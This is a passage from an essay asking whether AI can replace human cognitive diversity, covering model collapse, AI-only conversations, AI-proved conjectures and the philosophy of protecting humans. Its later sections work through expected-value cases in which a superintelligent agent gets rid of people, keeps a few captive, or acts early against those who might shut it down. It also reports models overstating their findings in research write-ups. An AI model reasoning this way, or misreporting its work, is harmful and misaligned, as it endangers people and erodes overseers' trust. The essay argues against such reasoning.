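Accumulation only delays the loss here, because human text is a shrinking share of the collection. Keeping that share fixed stops the drift. Consistent with this, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* reports that models trained on accumulated data still do worse than models trained only on real data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough.

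None of these remedies strictly requires people to keep writing, since the same old text can serve as the human half every time. An archive could therefore preserve past variety but not add to it.

### Checking what machines write

A second remedy is to filter machine output before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this for linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data, and derives when retraining on checked output improves a model. Filtering reduces noise but can add bias. Suppose a model's estimates of the library's opening-day visitors scatter widely around the true figure of 1,000, and a checker rejects everything below 950 or above 1,250. The remaining estimates are much less scattered, but their average is now too high. The filter helps if it removes more error from scatter than it adds through bias. After many rounds,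 little scatter is left to remove, but the checker's bias remains.

Mathematics comes close to having a checker that is never wrong, because programs such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. A model could prove theorems, discard the failures and train on the rest, and its training data would stay true without any person writing more of it. However, Lean doesn't check whether the successful proofs all use the same method, or whether a theorem is interesting, and there are endless true statements about numbers that nobody has any reason to study.

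### Models with only each other to talk to

Model output may lose variety even without retraining. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) put three copies of a model in a conversation with no topic or goal. They prompted each copy that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could take any action it wanted. Each copy could see the recent conversation and retrieve older parts of it, but received no outside information. The researchers ran five models this way, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each for 1,000 rounds.

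The models kept using new words, but what they said changed little in meaning. Kong and colleagues computed an embedding for every ten rounds and measured its cosine distance from that of the first ten. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance was only 0.19. In a separate analysis based on word counts, the effective number of topics in a stretch of conversation fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

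For comparison, the researchers took six questions from the discussion site Reddit and had models discuss them at the same length as people had. They measured how far each discussion moved from its opening. They also estimated the number of distinct meanings in every 20 short passages, counting similar ones as partly the same.

| Who discussed the question | Average distance from the opening | Distinct meanings per 20 passages |
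|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.51 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.41 | 4.9 |
| Phi-4 | 0.35 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.28 | 3.6 |

The newest of the four models was the least varied. The Reddit discussions had more participants than the model conversations, which had three each, but most of the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of remedy. None reliably widened the conversations, including several that ought to help if different agents are enough to keep a group varied:

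- A group made up of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 did not reliably do better than three copies of one model.
- Neither did agents with long personas based on the lives of the economist Herbert Simon, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Deborah Mayo.
- Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds changed the conversation briefly, after which it returned to its old range.
- A temperature of 2 gave Phi-4 about 36 times as many different words, but most of the output was incoherent and the average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02.
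- Training a small model to seek variety did make separate runs differ more, but only because each run got stuck repeating its own nonsense. One wrote variations on "next step" in English and Chinese.

A model talking to itself showed the same early movement followed by a plateau, so the cause probably isn't that the agents agree too readily. Reducing one model's tendency to agree by 58 percent made no difference. The researchers suspect that phrases become more likely to appear again once they have been used, and that words that were rare at the start drop out. If developers later trained a model on such conversations, the text would already have lost some of its variety.

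This is good evidence that adding more agents or personas doesn't by itself keep a conversation varied, but weaker evidence that people would do better in the same position. In a larger sample of Reddit threads, the distance from the first comment was already 0.69 at the second comment and only 0.75 at the ninety-second. The people started out far more varied than the models, but moved little further from where they began. They also had separate lives to draw on and new things to report, whereas the models had only the transcript. A fairer comparison would have three people talk for 1,000 turns with no outside input, and they might well run out of things to say too.

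The experiment also ran most versions only three times, so it could have missed moderate improvements. It cut the models off from all outside information, not just from people, and Kong and colleagues leave open how outside data would change their results.

### Open problems solved by one system

Recent mathematics provides the best case against the need for human variety. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced from about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most were the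 work of a single agent answering a single prompt.

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which settles how closely efficient programs can approximate the best answer to many optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes on his blog, *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the manuscript almost unreadable without AI help, but she saw in it a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information unlike those researchers had been using. This is evidence that a model can do more than rearrange what people have already thought of.

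Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979, followed seven weeks later. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have more terms, with over six billion for a 13 by 13 table, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The determinant has a shortcut that makes it fast to calculate. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it takes must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

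Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the 47-year-old conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, about six hours apart. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two proofs take different approaches. The next day OpenAI released nine more papers. One proved that the time needed to multiply two large matrices grows as the 2.25th power of their size, settling a question open since 1969. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. The models were therefore building general tools as well as solving separate problems.

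Communities of mathematicians with different training and favourite methods had worked on some of these questions for decades. If one system can answer them in an afternoon, great ability can evidently substitute for variety. This is strong evidence against any claim that hard problems always need a diverse group of people.

The release shows how much a machine adds to mathematicians. It does not show that people have nothing to add, because the list contained only problems that people had tried and failed to solve, so it was not a neutral test. In Hong and Page's terms, a solver that can continue from the points where the others get stuck is valuable to the group partly because it is different from them. Finding out how much mathematicians add to the machine would require counting how many of the roughly 3,600 problems the model did not solve are solved first by people, alone or with its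 help. Later models may also solve many of them.

The phrase "a single prompt" also understates the human contribution. Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture, and Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP differ. The models learned mathematics from papers by generations of people who disagreed about methods. Moshkovitz complained that the manuscript uses earlier work without an explanation of why it applies, which is poor exposition but also a sign of how much the proof relies on that work. Many people built Lean and its library of definitions. A single model that thinks for three hours can also try many approaches before it settles on one. Still, the proofs didn't need a varied group of living people working on them at the time.

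Some of the new mathematics came from people working with a machine. The day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted faster algorithms for two classic problems. An Anthropic model had supplied the crucial idea, and the two researchers worked out an explanation that others could follow.

### A training method the models didn't find

Models have done less well in tests of AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and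 Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

A second Epoch test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), gave six models a wider range of tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

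These weaknesses reduce variety. A model that stays with its first idea will not explore much, even if it could have produced many others. A model that prefers its own output will discard useful differences when choosing between its own work and someone else's. Adding more agents wouldn't correct this if they all shared that preference.

The October test is a demanding comparison, though, because the human method was one success in a field where many teams try many things and most attempts never become well-known papers. A single researcher with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer might also have fallen far short. The result may therefore reflect the value of having many teams as much as the value of having human ones. The test also covers only one invention, and current models are improving quickly.

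Evidence also suggests that AI already speeds up real research considerably. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* summarizes an October 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as before and credited AI with roughly 80 percent of that. The estimate is compatible with Epoch's results because Anthropic's staff still worked alongside the models, and models can do a large share of a laboratory's work while still being poor at running a project alone.

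### Choosing what to study

These results differ partly because finding a mistake takes fewer resources in some tasks than in others. OpenAI's model failed on about nine problems in ten, but where Lean can check a proof, a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. A proposed training method also has a measurable result, but each test requires an expensive experiment. A model therefore can't try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, so poor judgment about which idea to try first does much more harm.

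Choosing a question is harder still, because its value may not be clear for decades. Nobody in 1979 could have scored Valiant's conjecture by how much mathematics it would inspire. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said, in a statement that Aaronson reproduces, that mathematicians must be able to ask their own questions and explore directions that no company has selected to show off an AI system. If everyone spent their time digesting machine proofs instead, mathematicians could end up asking a narrower range of questions, even if more of them were answered.

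None of this shows that machines can't choose good problems. OpenAI's release tested whether a model could solve existing problems, so it provides little evidence either way. The shared framework behind the November results suggests that models can at least recognize when one idea will be useful in several places, and that usefulness is part of what makes a question good. Researchers could test this ability more fully by training a model only on mathematics from before 1979, asking it for promising new problems, and checking whether any proved as fruitful as Valiant's. The main obstacle is that there may be too little pre-1979 text to train a strong model.

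## What follows for the protection of humans

If later models meet all three standards of substitution, and adding people to them brings no further benefit, the diversity-based argument for protecting humans would fail. Humans could still deserve protection, because an argument with a false premise can have a true conclusion. For example, if the town council could get every useful idea and warning about its library from machines, it could stop asking the twelve residents for advice, but this would not give it the right to knock down their houses.

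If AI can substitute for human cognitive diversity, one instrumental reason to protect humans lapses, meaning a reason to keep them as a means to something else. Immanuel Kant, in *From Kant's Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, calls commands based on such reasons hypothetical. They apply only to people who want a certain result, so anyone who gives up that purpose or finds a better means can ignore them. Kant also points out that such commands work equally well for good and bad purposes, since a doctor and a poisoner can each follow sound instructions. Similarly, an AI planning a war might find varied human advisers as useful as an AI looking for a cure would.

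### Final and instrumental value

Other reasons to protect people start from the idea that they matter for their own sake. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996) separates two questions that philosophers often conflate. A thing can be good as an end (final value) or as a means (instrumental value), and its goodness can lie in the thing itself (intrinsic) or come from something outside it (extrinsic). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be worth keeping for its own sake, but only because of its history, so its value is final and extrinsic.

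Something valued for its own sake, or as having final value, can lose that value when it stops being useful. Korsgaard suggests that people value some luxurious tools this way only on condition that the tools are useful, and a beautifully enamelled frying pan may be one of them. If humans had final value only on that condition, they would lose it once there was a good enough substitute. But not all final value depends on usefulness, since Lincoln's pen can have it without being able to write. A claim to protection that survives substitution has to rest on something other than present usefulness, such as people's capacity to suffer or the respect they are owed.

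The value a thing has can also differ from the way someone values it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, points out that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew its use. A miser values money for its own sake although it is only a means, and a schemer treats a person as a mere means although the person has value in herself. A superintelligence could make the schemer's mistake about humans. So whether humans deserve protection is a separate question from whether an AI would protect them, and evidence about substitution bears almost entirely on the second.

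### Price and dignity

Kant writes that everything has either a price, meaning that an equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, meaning that it has no equivalent. He gives skill and hard work a market price, and wit and lively imagination a "fancy" price, based on taste rather than need. People who defend cognitive diversity praise much the same qualities. On Kant's view, a machine could replace all of them without affecting human dignity.

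Kant thinks people have dignity because they are rational beings who can act on moral laws they give themselves. When he describes the ideal community of such beings, he deliberately sets aside their personal differences. On this view, someone who thought exactly like everyone else would have as much dignity as the most original person alive.

Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is a status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly takes Kant to be describing how we ought to behave towards people. It observes that if every rational being had infinite value, any world with people in it would be the best possible world, a conclusion Kant rejected. The difference between a status and an amount of value matters here because any amount of value can be outweighed by a greater one. If dignity is a status, a proposal to swap one person for a thousand highly original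 machines can't be justified just by increasing the number of machines.

Kant's account has its own difficulties. It ties dignity to reason, so it needs a further argument to cover babies. It would also extend dignity to any AI that was rational in Kant's sense, which would give the AI moral claims without removing anyone else's. The account also doesn't predict what an AI would do. Kant holds that the moral law binds every rational being, but he admits that experience can never prove anyone has acted from duty alone.

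### Keeping what could be replaced

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for a general bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. In one of his examples, someone cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen objects that this treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. The same objection applies to replacing humanity with machines that are equally varied, or slightly more so.

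Cohen's bias has limits, though. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints the essay, treats the bias as extra value that an existing thing has over any replacement. Suppose a statue is worth 10 and the bias adds 3. The owner should then refuse a replacement worth 12 but accept one worth 14. If the owner mistakenly accepts the one worth 12, however, the bias raises its value to 15, and the owner should now refuse the one worth 14. Bader concludes that it would be better to give existing things a status that people must respect. Protecting humanity by a bias alone has the same problem, since good enough machines would outweigh the bias, and it would then protect the machines.

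Some philosophers doubt that there is a principle here. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) agrees that nobody would trade their loved ones for better relationships with strangers, but suggests that this only shows how love distorts our preferences. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) notes that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases without a special bias. They can count a thing's historical significance, such as that of Lincoln's pen, as part of its final value.

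The most useful version here comes from Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021). Nebel points out that some things are good for their own sake but still replaceable. For example, nobody has reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. He proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and its survival is good for it. People fit this description better than anything else does. If someone killed Ines and built an equally original machine, Ines would lose the rest of her life. The machine's existence would not make up for that loss because, as many philosophers hold, coming into existence isn't better for anyone than never existing.

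Nebel's principle would still apply if AI could completely substitute for human cognitive diversity, and unlike any argument from variety, it protects particular people. It gives less support to the survival of humanity as a whole, because it provides no reason to have children. The University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015) summarizes a lecture on that question, in which Samuel Scheffler argued that our disposition to preserve what we value strongly supports concern for the people who come after us. But his argument starts from what we already value, so it wouldn't apply to a machine that didn't value humanity.

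### If machines cannot supply the variety

If human variety is instead useful and machines can't match it, an agent that wanted variety would have a reason to keep humans. How many it would keep, and how it would treat them, would depend on how much each one adds.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out a way to measure this for endangered species. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, starts from the distance between each pair of items in a collection. The diversity V of a collection S is

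V(S) = the largest value, over all members x, of V(S without x) + d(x)

where d(x) is the distance from x to its nearest neighbour among the others, and a single item has a diversity of zero. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applies the measure to the world's fifteen species of crane, using distances based on how well their DNA matches. The Eurasian and hooded cranes are only 7 units apart. The demoiselle crane is 110 from the Eurasian and 104 from the hooded. The demoiselle and the Eurasian alone therefore have a diversity of 110, and adding the hooded crane brings it to 117. No other order gives a higher total.

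| Species lost | Diversity of the remaining two | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demoiselle crane | 7 | 110 |
| Eurasian crane | 104 | 13 |
| Hooded crane | 110 | 7 |

A near-duplicate adds little diversity, and Weitzman notes that losing one of two identical populations would not reduce diversity. If people's claims to protection worked like this, each person's claim would depend on who else existed. The claim would disappear if the person had a perfect digital twin, and grow if everyone similar to them died.

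The survey research on people with matching profiles found that real people are far from identical. But a fairly small group can contain most of their differences. A random sample of 1,000 people has, on average, 99.9 percent of the whole population's variance on any trait. However, an agent would need a random sample of about three million to have a 95 percent chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million trait. That is still less than a two-thousandth of humanity, and an agent that could choose people deliberately would need fewer. A larger population would probably produce more new ideas over time, so an agent that wanted those ideas would have reason to keep more people. It would stop adding them once supporting another person took more resources than their ideas were worth.

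The agent also wouldn't have to leave humans free. Weitzman mentions that cranes can breed in captivity, so it is easier to keep a crane species alive than to keep it alive in the wild. A population can also recover from very low numbers. The only wild flock of whooping cranes grew from 16 birds in 1941 to about 150 by the time he wrote. By the same standards, a programme to conserve humans could succeed even if most people died or the survivors were held captive, which would be a catastrophe for us.

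A later rule of Weitzman's ranks species for a place on Noah's Ark. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains that it counts a species' distinctiveness, D, separately from any other benefit, U, such as the usefulness of goats or the charm of pandas. In full, the rule is

priority = (D + U) × gain in the chance of survival / cost

Machines that thought as people do would lower humanity's distinctiveness (D) but not its direct utility (U), so even under this purely economic rule, substitution would weaken only one of the two reasons to protect humans. But just as Noah saves each species by taking a few animals and leaving the rest to drown, the rule could preserve humanity without protecting most individual people.

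An agent that valued variety might even act against people's wishes. Suppose the young people in a remote village want to learn a world language and move to the city. They would probably end up thinking more like everyone else, so the agent would have a reason to stop them. Someone who cared about the villagers might regret the loss of their language but would let them decide.

Weitzman writes that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often really mean that it is beautiful or majestic. Likewise, many who say that humanity's variety makes it worth saving may care about humanity for other reasons, and those reasons would support protecting far more people than variety would.

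### How long uncertainty could protect people

Nobody yet knows whether AI can replace human cognitive diversity, and that uncertainty can be a reason for caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for decisions such as whether to build on wilderness. A developer can build on a forest later, but can't restore the original forest afterward. If waiting will reveal how valuable the forest is, keeping both options open has value. Economists call the expected gain from waiting the quasi-option value.

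Suppose a powerful agent that cares only about results is deciding whether to keep a human population or put the same resources to another use. The other use would yield 50 units in each of two periods. People would yield 30 units in the first period. In the second, there is a 20 percent chance that they will prove irreplaceable and yield 200, and an 80 percent chance that they will yield only 10. The agent will learn which by the end of the first period.

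| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Get rid of people now | 50 + 50 | 100 |
| Commit to keeping them for both periods | 30 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 10 | 78 |
| Keep them for one period, then decide | 30 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 50 | 110 |

An agent that compared only the first two choices would get rid of people. Waiting is 10 units better than either, even though the agent thinks people are probably replaceable. So uncertainty about whether people can be replaced can give even an agent with no moral concern a reason to protect them.

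The protection may be brief, however. In this example, the agent has an 80 percent chance of getting rid of people after one period. It wouldn't wait even that long if it believed from the start that the chance of people being irreplaceable was below about 13 percent.

Doubt would last much longer if the evidence came slowly. Suppose the agent starts out giving a 50 percent probability that people are irreplaceable, and that if they are, a problem only they can solve turns up in 30 percent of decades. After five decades without such a problem, the probability falls to 14 percent. If such problems turned up in only 1 percent of decades, it would still be 49 percent after five decades without one and 27 percent after a thousand years. Evidence about the insurance value of human variety would also come slowly, because that value concerns rare problems that nobody foresaw.

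But slow evidence also weakens the case for waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. If the agent in the example had only an even chance of learning the answer in the first period, the expected value of waiting would fall from 110 to 95, and the agent would do better to get rid of people at once. Fast evidence thus gives the agent a good reason to wait, but only for a short time. When evidence is slow, the agent stays uncertain for longer but learns little by waiting, so it has reason to keep people only if they are worth keeping at the current odds.

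The argument has other weak points:

- It requires the loss to be irreversible. The OECD notes that people can partly regrow a forest and may one day recreate extinct species. An agent that could rebuild humanity from records would have little reason to keep anyone alive in the meantime.
- It assumes that information arrives whatever the agent decides, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. If the agent could find out whether machines cope alone only by letting them try, keeping people in every role would teach it nothing. It could run a trial with people in reserve, but a small reserve might be enough.
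- Waiting can have irreversible costs too. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where delay saves money that may prove unnecessary but lets the damage grow. An agent that feared people might shut it down or build a rival could use the same arithmetic to justify acting early.

Testing whether AI can substitute for human cognitive diversity does not reduce uncertainty about whether people matter for their own sake. An agent that took seriously the possibility that they do would have a reason for caution that didn't weaken as models improved.

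### A functional defence and an intrinsic one

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) makes a similar separation for diversity within human society. Its functional defence of diversity is that any one mind notices only some of the things that go wrong, so a society needs people who notice different things. When schools, courts and the press shut out a group, the whole society loses the warnings its members would have given, so discrimination also harms those who discriminate. In the library example, a council that ignored the resident in a wheelchair would learn too late that the bus stops on the wrong side of the road.

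Takahashi insists that the loss of useful warnings can't be the only objection to discrimination, because anyone society judged less useful would then have no defence. The argument therefore also rests on intrinsic value. Each person's history has given them a sensitivity to particular errors that nobody else can replace, whether or not it is ever useful. Ignoring it excludes them before they have spoken, which Takahashi considers wrong even if no useful warning is lost.

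The separation is right, but the intrinsic defence is weaker than it looks. Being unique doesn't make a thing worth protecting, since every pebble is unique. The defence also describes people as detectors of errors, even if it doesn't require the errors to matter. If a digital twin shared someone's sensitivities exactly, that person would no longer be irreplaceable in Takahashi's sense, yet killing them would be just as wrong. Nebel's account handles this case better, because death would still be bad for the person who died.

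Another of Takahashi's arguments remains strong even if AI can fully substitute for human cognitive diversity. Takahashi argues that the ability to detect errors doesn't confer the authority to decide which of them matter. This is a reply to people who may want to hand government to AI because it can detect more problems than humans can. A machine might foresee every effect of closing a village school and still have no right to decide for the village that the savings are worth it.

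### Agents that respond only to usefulness

None of these moral arguments would influence an agent that didn't care about morality. It could understand Kant perfectly and agree that people would be worse off dead without changing its plans. But it would still respond to instrumental reasons, which make up most of Miller's letter to a future AI. If people can't be sure of making a superintelligence care about morality, it makes sense to find out what use it would have for humans.

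Humans' usefulness to an AI agent would be an unsafe basis for protecting them. The agent would estimate for itself what people are worth, and it could recalculate whenever a better substitute appeared. If it wrongly concluded that people were replaceable and killed them, it couldn't undo the mistake. Even if it correctly concluded that humanity was worth keeping, it might save only a few million people, in captivity. Relying on usefulness would also give people a reason to keep machines bad at thinking differently, even though more varied machines might help to cure diseases or catch one another's errors.

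I find the reply convincing against relying on usefulness alone, but usefulness can still help when an agent has some moral concern.

Suppose an agent gives up 3 units of value by keeping people alive and gains 2 from their variety. If it cared about people for their own sake, it would keep them as long as it valued their survival at more than 1 unit. If their variety were worth nothing, it would have to value their survival at more than 3. So when human variety is useful, an agent may keep people even if its concern for them would not be enough on its own. An agent with no concern for people would get rid of them in both cases.
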